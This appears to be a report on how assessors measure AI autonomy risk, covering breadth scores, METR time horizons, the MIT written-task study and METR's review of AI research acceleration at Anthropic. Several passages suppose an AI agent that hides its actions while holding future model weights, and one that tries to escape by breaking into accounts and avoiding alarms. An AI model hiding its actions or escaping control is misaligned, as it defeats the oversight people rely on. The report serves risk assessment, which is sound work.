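The risk chapter does compare the model with professionals, but one field at a time and in much more depth. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant pathologists and three generalists, each worked with an AI expert to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This is better evidence of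 whether AI can replace scarce experts than 30 assorted health-care tasks would be.

METR says in its progress report that it wants better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, and a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to what systems can do in the real world. Its risk assessments cover a whole company and draw on real-world effects and information from the developer as well as test results.

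### How much a high score should change an estimate

The weakness of each step doesn't make a breadth score worthless as evidence. Its value depends on how much more often dangerous systems get high scores than harmless ones do:

new odds = old odds × (share of dangerous systems with a high score ÷ share of harmless systems with a high score)

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system has the skills for some route to loss of control. If 90 percent of systems with those skills score high on breadth, but so do 60 percent of systems without them, a high score raises the estimate to about 14 percent. Passing a direct test of the skills would raise it to 50 percent if 90 percent of systems with the skills passed and only 10 percent of those without them did.

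In this example, a low breadth score would be more informative than a high one, since it would reduce the estimated probability that a system is dangerous from 10 to about 3 percent. But this reduction depends on dangerous systems nearly always being broad. If skill at AI research or hacking is enough to make a system dangerous, many dangerous systems will have low breadth scores. If 60 percent of both dangerous and non-dangerous systems scored high, neither a high score nor a low one would change the estimate.

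An assessor who already knows a system's general index should expect to learn even less from its occupational coverage. Breadth and dangerous skills may rise together mostly because developers are building more capable systems, and the correlation would be weaker among systems with the same general index.

### A safe generalist and a dangerous specialist

A developer could build a system to produce office documents and train it on good work from 40 of GDPval's 44 occupations. If it met the success standard in only those 40, its breadth score would be 91 percent. It could still be fairly safe if the developer had left hacking and AI research out of its training, gave it no internet access, and had people check every document before using it. The score would not measure the limits on the system's skills or the restrictions on its use, both of which would contribute to its safety.

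Another developer might build an agent only to improve AI models and find weaknesses in software. It might meet the standard for only two occupations, software developers and computer and information systems managers, which would give it a breadth score of 4.5 percent. But if it worked inside the developer's systems, had access to the weights of future models and sometimes hid its actions, it would be far more dangerous than the first developer's agent.

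Real frontier models are less lopsided than the specialist because developers improve them in many fields at once, but they still have some of its unevenness. Around the time METR estimated that AI was nearly doubling the speed of AI research at Anthropic, even the two models ranked highest on Epoch AI's general index fell short of its standard for employees, as Hong reported.

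## How time horizons differ between kinds of work

What a specialist or generalist agent can do without supervision also depends on how long a task it can complete. Most published time horizons come from software tasks. An assessor who quotes one for a system that might buy computing power or win over a supplier assumes the figure also holds for that work.

METR calculates horizons with a logistic curve:

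probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the system's time horizon and *b* is the success-duration slope. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50 percent. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by *b*. On METR's software tasks the slope averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds by about 1.8. A system with a four-hour horizon should succeed on 77 percent of one-hour tasks, 65 percent of two-hour tasks and 35 percent of eight-hour tasks.

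The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Odds of 80 percent are four to one, which is 1.39 in log odds, so:

80 percent horizon = *h* ÷ 2^(1.39 ÷ *b*)

With a slope of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. For the system with a 50 percent horizon of four hours, that is about 48 minutes.

Success falls with task length partly because longer tasks have more steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result. If a system ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, success would decay exponentially and the 80 percent horizon would always be about a third of the 50 percent one. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares this model with METR's curve, and notes that METR's doesn't assume exponential decay but requires estimating an extra number for each system. Neither curve shows whether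 the risk of failure rises or falls as an agent works. Finding that out takes repeated runs of the same task, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

The human times used in the formula are inexact. METR has software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had too few valid timings and used an expert's value instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a four-hour horizon might be under two hours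 or more than nine.

### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the model to nine existing benchmarks. The systems it covered are now far behind the best, but the paper is still a useful comparison of horizons in different fields.

| Kind of task | 50 percent time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
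| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | Not estimated |

The same generation of systems could have a horizon of over an hour in one field and about a minute in another. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also pointed out that the benchmarks left out most of the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

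Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain the short horizons for computer use. The OSWorld paper attributed 75 percent of failures on its benchmark, one of the two in that group, to this problem. An agent that clicks inaccurately could fail a two-minute task that it understood, and better clicking would lengthen its horizon without any improvement in planning. METR doubted that this explained the results on WebArena, the other benchmark.

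Some of the horizons also depend on an assumed slope. Where METR had only an overall score for a benchmark, it set the slope at 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose a system passes 30 percent of tasks that all take a person four minutes. Its horizon is about 90 seconds with a slope of 0.6, but 23 seconds with a slope of 0.25. The slope matters more when the horizon is further from the lengths of the tasks in the benchmark.

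In video understanding, a video's length hardly predicted how difficult the questions about it were. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions correctly on videos of under two minutes and 67 percent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated from those scores that the model would stay above 50 percent until videos ran past 1,000 minutes, but that figure is a very poor measure of its ability to do 16 hours of work. A question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, and a person with a video player can skip most of the footage. Irrelevant footage could have hidden a relationship, so METR also measured length by counting only the clips needed for the answer, and again found little or no effect.

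Price was no better as a substitute for working time. On SWE-Lancer's freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with pay.

METR therefore considered the link between human time and success too weak for a meaningful horizon if more than half of the models on a benchmark had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. It suggested that a plain percentage score may be more informative in such cases.

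### Week-long tasks and weak judgement

METR has since moved to harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised suite, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

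Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

The update also tested judgement in AI research, with much weaker results. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

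A likely reason for the gap is that developers can train models by reinforcement learning wherever a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. The week-long horizon therefore mainly describes work with results that a program can check. Designing an evaluation may take a researcher less than a week, but a model that never produces a useful one has no horizon for that kind of work, however short the task.

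### Written answers judged by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the study that collected written examples of thousands of O\*NET tasks, covers far more kinds of work. Its researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, contrast two ways AI might advance through the economy. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply with task length, so a better model suddenly becomes reliable at a group of tasks that earlier models failed. In a rising tide, success falls much less steeply with task length, and it improves gradually on short and long tasks alike.

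The July 2026 version draws on 6,648 O\*NET tasks and 60,845 evaluations. For each task, GPT-5 wrote six scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information, and the study used one or two of them. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote the answers, each a single text of up to 700 words. The models could not use software or ask colleagues questions.

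People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long each task would take a person. They rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it, with 7 meaning usable without edits. The models met that standard 60 percent of the time. The models did at least as well as an average worker in 50 percent of cases and better in 27 percent.

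Task length had little effect on success. A task ten times as long had log odds of success 0.27 lower, a drop of about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate. Newer models improved on older ones by about the same amount at every length. Larger models had their greatest advantage on short tasks.

The next table shows six of the 22 job families, with slopes per tenfold increase in task length. A positive slope means agents did slightly better on longer tasks.

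| Job family | Success rate | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | −0.29 | 0.06 |
| Management | 56.0% | −0.28 | 0.06 |
| Health-care practitioners | 64.9% | −0.06 | 0.07 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The models did best in repair and worst in law. The study kept only tasks that a model could do in writing, so the repair results cover little more than paperwork and don't show that AI is better at fixing boilers than at reading contracts.

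The evidence that the curve is flat in every field is much stronger than the evidence that it is flatter in some fields than in others. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* describes the slopes as differing sharply between families, and about half of them are clearly negative while the rest can't be distinguished from zero. But the standard errors are large, and by a standard test on the published figures, slopes this varied would turn up more than one time in ten even if all 22 families shared the same slope.

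Some widely quoted figures come only from the April 2026 version, which covered over 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations, according to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. That version reported success rates from 47 percent in legal work to 73 percent in repair, and slopes that differed by job family. Its overall slope was 0.31 per tenfold increase. In the July version, the overall slope is 0.27, and 0.31 is the slope for frontier models, the best of each period.

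### What a flat curve does to a horizon

METR gives its slope per doubling and MIT per tenfold increase. A tenfold increase is about 3.32 doublings, so METR's slope of 0.6 is about 2.0 per tenfold increase, more than six times MIT's 0.31.

Suppose two systems both have a four-hour horizon, one with METR's slope and the other with MIT's. The first succeeds on 88 percent of 24-minute tasks and 12 percent of 40-hour tasks, and the second on 58 and 42 percent. The horizon separates work the first system can usually do from work it usually can't, while the second system is about equally good at work on either side.

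The difference becomes much larger when the required success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent. The last column of this table shows how many times shorter each horizon becomes.

| Data | Slope per doubling | Slope per tenfold increase | Times shorter at 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 0.83 | 47 |
| MIT's written tasks, frontier models | 0.09 | 0.31 | 30,000 |
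| MIT's written tasks, all models | 0.08 | 0.27 | 140,000 |

A frontier model released in August 2025 had a 50 percent horizon of about 1,400 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about three minutes, calculated from MIT's published coefficients. The 50 percent horizon is far longer than nearly all the tasks in the study. Both horizons come from the same results, in which success on 90-minute tasks was a little over 70 percent. That percentage is much easier to interpret than either horizon. Even the steepest job family, personal care, has a slope of only 0.12 per doubling of task length, less than half of METR's minimum.

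Doubling times mislead in the same way. When success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in success rates greatly lengthens the 50 percent horizon. Horizons doubled every 2.7 months in the MIT study, compared with every four months in METR's software study, but success rates rose more slowly in the MIT study. A four-month doubling time with a slope of 0.6 adds 1.8 to the log odds of success each year, enough to raise success on a given task from 50 to 86 percent. The models in the MIT study gained 0.41 a year, enough to raise it from 50 to 60 percent. For this reason, MIT's researchers prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

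Differences in slope may also explain part of a dispute about real research work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google, including those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). He finds that, at 80 percent success, the METR-style estimates are 33 times OpenAI's horizon and 41 times Google's. He concludes that the well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

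But comparing the curves at 80 percent success magnifies any difference in slope. If the two curves for OpenAI's models crossed 50 percent at the same task length, a slope of about 0.6 per tenfold increase in task length for in-house work would produce the whole 33-fold gap. Naam's METR-style figures are also extrapolations from Epoch AI's general index, not direct measurements. His comparison is still good evidence that agents are less reliable in real research than on test tasks, but weaker evidence that they can manage only tasks 33 times shorter. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised will care more about reliability than about the 50 percent point.

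### Why the two slopes might differ

MIT's researchers refitted METR's data and got a slope of 1.08 per tenfold increase in task length, a little over half of METR's own figure. They don't explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is pooling, or fitting one curve to weak and strong models together. The weak models fail at lengths where the strong ones still succeed, so the combined curve falls more gradually than any single model's. The refitted slope is also four times the 0.27 that the MIT researchers found in their own data. Pooling probably doesn't explain that gap, because the curves they fitted to single models were not systematically steeper than the pooled one.

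METR's tasks are mostly software, while MIT's come from nearly the whole economy. This difference in field can't be the main reason for the gap between their slopes, because MIT's computer and mathematical family has a slope of only 0.29. Very short tasks don't explain the gap either, since removing them from METR's data lowered the refitted slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

What the system has to do within each field is a better candidate. METR's agents run code and build on their earlier steps, while MIT's models write one answer. MIT's researchers show how this could affect the slope. In their model, a task contains a chain of steps that depend on each other, and the slope is:

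*b* = *g* ÷ *s*

Here *g* measures how quickly the chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the task, and *s* measures the variation in how many steps a model completes before a fatal mistake. A bug in the first hour of a programming task can spoil everything after it, so *g* is high. A long memo may just have more sections than a short one, and a weak third section doesn't spoil the fourth, so *g* may be lower.

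Partial credit might explain the flat curve in MIT's data. For most of METR's tasks, a program decides whether the result passes, and a longer task has more parts that can fail. A worker imagining a manager's reaction might forgive a slip in one part of a long answer. If so, a stricter standard should make the curve steeper. Instead, the slope fell slightly, from 0.26 for answers at least as good as an average worker's to 0.21 for superior ones. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a worker can demand higher overall quality and still not check every figure.

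Random mistakes by graders pull success rates towards 50 percent and flatten the curve. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time, which would fit an error rate of about 18 percent. Errors at that rate would reduce a slope of 2.0 to about 1.3. Reducing it to 0.31 would require an error rate of 42 percent, and no measured success rate could then exceed 58 percent. Frontier models scored above 70 percent on 90-minute tasks, so random error can't be the main cause.

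Lenient ratings could hide a steeper decline in success as tasks get longer. For frontier models in spring 2024, estimated success was 67 percent on six-minute tasks and 44 percent on tasks of about five days. If 40 percent of workers had accepted any fluent answer, the slope among the other workers would be about 0.8. MIT's researchers used attention checks and discarded 43 percent of the data they first collected, so carelessness on that scale is unlikely. But even a careful worker may accept a plausible plan for a five-day job, because its faults would appear only when somebody tried to carry it out.

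If the estimated task times are wrong, short and long tasks get mixed up and the curve flattens. In the MIT researchers' simulation, estimates had to be off by a factor of 5.5 in either direction, typically, to flatten a slope of 1.08 to 0.27. Flattening METR's slope of 2.0 to that level would take an even larger error. The researchers consider this implausible, and they are probably right about random errors in estimating time.

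The time estimate may also cover more work than the test contains, a problem their simulation doesn't address. Every model got about 150 words and wrote at most 700, whether the worker thought the task took ten minutes or a week. If a task takes a week because an employee has to collect figures, wait for replies and revise two drafts, the scenario has already removed most of that time. Video length had the same defect as a measure of difficulty in METR's comparison, since the question stayed short however long the footage was. The 700-word limit could also make some tasks harder by hurting answers that needed more room, but 84 percent of answers stayed under 600 words.

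The difference in time horizons may be real: some work may not get much harder for AI as it gets longer. The Remote Labor Index partly supports this, because models did no worse on its longer projects, even though its projects run for many hours and end in finished files. GDPval is evidence against it, since win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Both suites give agents tools, so tools alone don't determine how much performance falls with task length.

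The form of MIT's test is probably the largest cause of its flat curve, with lenient grading also contributing. If so, the finding is sound for short written answers, but it would be a mistake to apply it to an agent that does the same jobs by operating software for a week. METR's steep slope is equally hard to apply to other occupations, because most work in GDPval's 44 occupations is unlike a programming task with an automatic check. To measure the slope for agents across occupations, researchers would have to time people on whole tasks and give agents the same files, tools and chances to ask questions.

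### Where METR's own curve is flat

Even in software, a given multiple of the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They let the data choose the shape:

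log odds of success = *a* − *b* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *a* is the system's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty, with the same *f* and *b* for every system. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's curve with a shared slope.

The fitted difficulty *f* rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

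Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves by holding back groups of related tasks and predicting the results on them. The curves beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates for some of these systems fell outside METR's 95 percent intervals. The two methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the picture of past AI progress more than the latest figures. It also doesn't bring METR's results closer to MIT's, because most of MIT's tasks take between one and ten hours, where METR's curve is steep.

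Nguyen and Fithian propose two checks before anyone relies on a horizon. The first is whether human time predicts difficulty for AI, which it does on METR's software tasks but hardly does in the MIT study. The second is whether equal steps in human time mean equal steps in difficulty, which is not the case between 2 and 30 minutes. For their analysis, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative and the human times well measured, and these assumptions matter most for claims about other occupations.

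If a horizon fails these checks, evaluators can report the ability *a* instead. Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general software ability than of the length of task a system can do. But ability has no unit such as hours, so it is as hard to interpret as the general indices that summarise many benchmarks.

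The reanalysis also found that when one system attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. METR's type of curve would predict about 60 percent if the runs were independent. A 50 percent success rate on four-hour tasks therefore mostly means that a system can reliably do some of them and reliably can't do others, rather than that it has an even chance on each. Running it again after a failure will help less than the curve suggests, and an employer who learns which tasks it can do may trust it with those even when they are much longer than its nominal 80 percent horizon.

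Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at tasks of about 30 hours. They warn that the straight line may not continue for longer tasks and that the curve could become flat or steep again. A 40-hour working week is beyond that range, so their results can't show whether the step from 30 to 40 hours was hard for AI or as easy as the step from three minutes to 25 minutes.

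## Combining breadth and time horizon in an assessment of autonomy risk

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) combined breadth and task length in one definition about two years before METR published its first time horizons. It defines a *t*-AGI as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-hour AGI could write short articles and do most office tasks, such as giving a legal opinion, while a one-month AGI could found a start-up or supervise a large project.

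A commenter on the post objected that tasks of equal length can differ enormously. Summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on a new laser sensor might each take a month, but the commenter expected AI to manage the summary soon and thought the research might need algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo replied that one-month tasks would become possible closer together than people might expect, though not all at once. METR's November 2026 results give the commenter some support, since models could finish week-long programming tasks but could not design a useful evaluation.

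### Ways to combine horizons

The safest summary is a table with a separate horizon for each field, like METR's comparison of nine benchmarks in July 2025. But a company that has to decide whether a model needs more testing usually wants a rule, and it is hard to write a rule for a whole table. If field *i* has a horizon *h*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, an assessor could use any of these:

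share above *T* = sum of *w*ᵢ over the fields where *h*ᵢ is greater than *T*

geometric mean horizon = product of all the *h*ᵢ, each raised to the power *w*ᵢ

route horizon = lowest *h*ᵢ among the skills that a route to loss of control requires

chance of completing a route = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *T* is a task length that the assessor chooses, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the system's chances of success at each step of the route. Each chance comes from the length of the step and the success curve for the step's field.

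| Measure | Main assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon for each field | Human time predicts difficulty in every field | Published by METR for nine benchmarks |
| *t*-AGI | Tasks of equal length are similarly hard | Published by Ngo |
| Highest complexity passed | Steps are comparable between fields | Published by Wang and colleagues |
| Share above *T* | The risk changes at *T* | Illustration |
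| Geometric mean horizon | Every doubling counts the same, and strong fields make up for weak ones | Illustration |
| Route horizon | The list of skills is complete, and nothing can replace a missing skill | Illustration |
| Chance of completing a route | Each step succeeds or fails independently | Illustration |

If the success curves in all fields have the same slope, the geometric mean of the horizons in the different fields is the task length at which the system's log odds of success, averaged over the fields, are zero. Doubling the horizon in one of five equally weighted fields raises this mean by 15 percent, whether the horizon goes from one minute to two or from 40 hours to 80.

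The weights could come from employment, pay or relevance to the risk, as for any breadth score. They could also come from the working-time shares of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who distinguish these from time horizons. A horizon is how long one piece of work takes, such as writing a chapter of a novel, while a time share is the part of an author's week spent writing.

### A specialist and a generalist

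In this invented example, two systems take tests in five equally weighted fields. The specialist has a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours in software and 15 minutes in each of the other four fields. The generalist has a horizon of two hours in all five. The success rates in the table assume METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling.

| Measure | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean of the horizons | 8.2 hours | 2 hours |
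| Geometric mean of the horizons | 41 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Share of fields above 1 hour | 20% | 100% |
| Share of fields above 8 hours | 20% | 0% |
| Average success rate on one-hour tasks | 38% | 65% |
| Average success rate on eight-hour tasks | 20% | 23% |
| Route horizon if the route needs all five fields | 15 minutes | 2 hours |
| Route horizon if the route needs only software | 40 hours | 2 hours |
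| Chance of completing five one-hour steps, one in each field | 0.3% | 11% |
| Chance of completing five one-hour steps, all in software | 82% | 11% |

The generalist has the larger share of fields at a one-hour threshold, but the specialist has the larger share at eight hours. The order changes at two hours, so an assessor who knew both systems' results could choose a threshold that ranks either system first. The order also changes if the route needs only software.

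A system's *t*-AGI rating is roughly its median horizon, because "most tasks" means more than half. The specialist is therefore a 15-minute AGI, and would be one whether its software horizon were 15 minutes or 15 years.

The geometric mean rises only slowly with the software horizon. To match the generalist's 120 minutes through software alone, the specialist would need a software horizon of about 8,200 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work. It would also reach that mean if its other four horizons rose from 15 to 57 minutes.

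The share of fields with a time horizon above a threshold can also exaggerate the differences between systems. The generalist has no field with a horizon above eight hours, yet it succeeds on 23 percent of eight-hour tasks, slightly more than the specialist's average of 20 percent. Average success at a few fixed task lengths is therefore worth reporting alongside any of these measures. It also works in fields where a horizon means little because success hardly depends on task length.

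### How errors in the horizons carry over

Errors in the time horizons carry over into every joint measure. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons may be too high by a factor of 2.3. If the generalist's horizons were all too high by the same factor, their true value would be 52 minutes. The generalist's geometric mean would fall in proportion, but its share of fields above one hour would fall from 100 percent to zero.

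Differences in slope cause another problem, because the same results can make a system look better or worse depending on the success rate the assessor chooses. Suppose the generalist's results in one field were like those in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, with a horizon of about 1,400 hours at 50 percent success and three minutes at 80 percent. Including this field would raise the generalist's geometric mean horizon from 2 hours to 7.4 hours at 50 percent success, but lower it from 24 minutes to 16 minutes at 80 percent.

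An assessor therefore needs both a horizon and a measured slope for each field, but few fields outside software have a measured slope for agents that use tools.

### Counting steps instead of hours

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't use human time at all. They object that the time people take depends on how able those people are as well as on how hard the task is. Instead, they use an automated procedure to group an agent's clicks and commands into steps that each have a purpose, such as adjusting the fonts in a title. A task's complexity is the number of steps at the finest level of detail. The agent's autonomy level is:

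autonomy = highest *k* for which *SR*(*k*) is at least *H*

*SR*(*k*) is the success rate on tasks with *k* steps, and *H* is the success rate the user requires. In one example, a user wants an agent to program a reinforcement learning algorithm with 80 percent reliability. Agents have succeeded too rarely on tasks that complex, so the recommendation is to split the job into smaller tasks and give them to the agent one at a time.

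Wang and colleagues calculated autonomy levels for different fields and skills from existing records of agents' work. Agents did best overall in software engineering, but even there their success fell sharply as tasks became more complex, and they showed greater autonomy in design. They were better at mental processes and at producing output than at finding information or coordinating with others. Weak coordination would handicap a system that had to survive on its own.

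For most fields, though, the records can't show a high level of autonomy. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had no more than six steps, so a low level may only mean that the agents weren't given anything harder. The results by field also pool many different agents, whereas an assessor usually has to judge one.

The step count is only a rough measure of difficulty. As a check, a language model compared pairs of tasks at neighbouring levels and judged the task with more steps to be more complex 82.6 percent of the time. The count also comes from what agents did, so a hard task might look simple if an agent gave up early.

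Taking the highest level passed can be misleading too. Suppose an agent succeeds on 85 percent of three-step tasks, 60 percent of four-step tasks and 82 percent of five-step tasks. If the required rate is 80 percent, its autonomy level is five, even though it often fails four-step tasks. Wang and colleagues require statistical confidence in the success rate, which should remove flukes based on a handful of tasks. A stricter rule would also require the agent to pass every lower level.

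### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the correct chance of completing a route only if the steps are independent. Otherwise, the rate for each step after the first must be the chance that it succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. For example, breaking into an administrator's account may make the next three steps easy, or it may set off an alarm that makes them impossible.

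The generalist's 65 percent chance of success at each of the five one-hour steps is consistent with completing the whole route anywhere from 0 to 65 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all five 11 percent of the time. If the same underlying strength or weakness decides every step, the steps succeed or fail together, and it completes the route 65 percent of the time. If failures at different steps coincide in the same attempt as rarely as possible, it might never complete the route.

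Retries have a similar effect. With three independent attempts at each step, the generalist's chance of completing the five-field route would rise from 11 to 80 percent, and the specialist's from 0.3 to 9 percent. Real gains would probably be smaller, because repeated runs of the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail. An agent trying to escape might also get only one try at some steps, since a failed break-in can alert the system's defenders.

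An assessor can narrow this range by testing a few complete routes in a controlled environment instead of multiplying results from separate tests. Complete routes are expensive to build, and an assessor can test only those that someone has thought of. The product of the separate results is still useful for deciding which routes to build first.

### Teams, tools and outside help

A single model's horizons may also understate what it can do with help. If the specialist and the generalist each took the work it was better at, the team would have a 40-hour horizon in software and a two-hour horizon elsewhere. Its geometric mean would be 3.6 hours, higher than either system's alone, and its shortest horizon would be two hours instead of the specialist's 15 minutes.

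This calculation assumes that agents can hand work to each other without losing anything. Coordination was one of the weaker areas in the records that Wang and colleagues analysed, so the agent team's true figures would be lower than calculated. Even so, it makes more sense to test the combination of models and tools that a system could plausibly get access to than to test each model alone.

Ngo extends the *t*-AGI definition to groups of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* people working together on a task for time *t*. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. If one professional is too low a standard for the risk in question, an assessor could compare the system with a much smaller group, such as ten security engineers working together for a month.

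### A specialist that speeds up AI research

The specialist's weak fields may not stay weak for long if it is good enough at AI research to help build a broader successor. If horizons in those fields doubled every four months, they would go from 15 minutes to two hours in a year, or in six months if the specialist doubled the pace of progress.

METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of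 AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer list that includes measurements from model training and forecasts for a future model. Neither list includes an occupational breadth score, though some of the benchmarks may have covered professional work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

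The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it could soon do so.

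Outsiders can't check most of the argument because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative for its main conclusions about risk. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose whether anything was redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have debated those interpretations.

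Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. METR took no payment from the company, but noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to developers. The assessment is still better evidence about AI research at Anthropic than any public test score, but its precision is limited and readers have to trust METR for much of it.

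Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress may require much more than a doubling of research effort. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI, Cotra puts the factor at two to three. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

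speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)²

Labour would then have to be four to nine times as productive. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's guess for October 2026 is closer to ten times. This figure depends heavily on the equal shares in the model, but Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times.

If Cotra is even roughly right, a system could greatly affect AI risk through one field, and neither a share of fields nor a geometric mean would reveal it. Assessors can therefore measure research acceleration separately, as METR did, and give it its own threshold.

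### A weak field behind a good average

Joint measures can also hide a weakness. For example, an average time horizon for AI research that covered only work that can be checked automatically would not reflect the poor judgement that METR found in November 2026.

A system has no time horizon in a field where it never succeeds. Substituting a small value causes the same problem as it does with scores of zero, because the geometric mean depends heavily on the value chosen. If the generalist failed completely in one of its five fields, its geometric mean would be 46 minutes with a substituted horizon of one minute and 20 minutes with one of one second.

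Writing the decision rule in terms of particular fields, such as "any horizon above eight hours in AI research or computer intrusion", is a better safeguard than only publishing the horizon for every field next to the joint score. Readers may still quote only the joint score when both are published.

### Trigger, estimate or safety case

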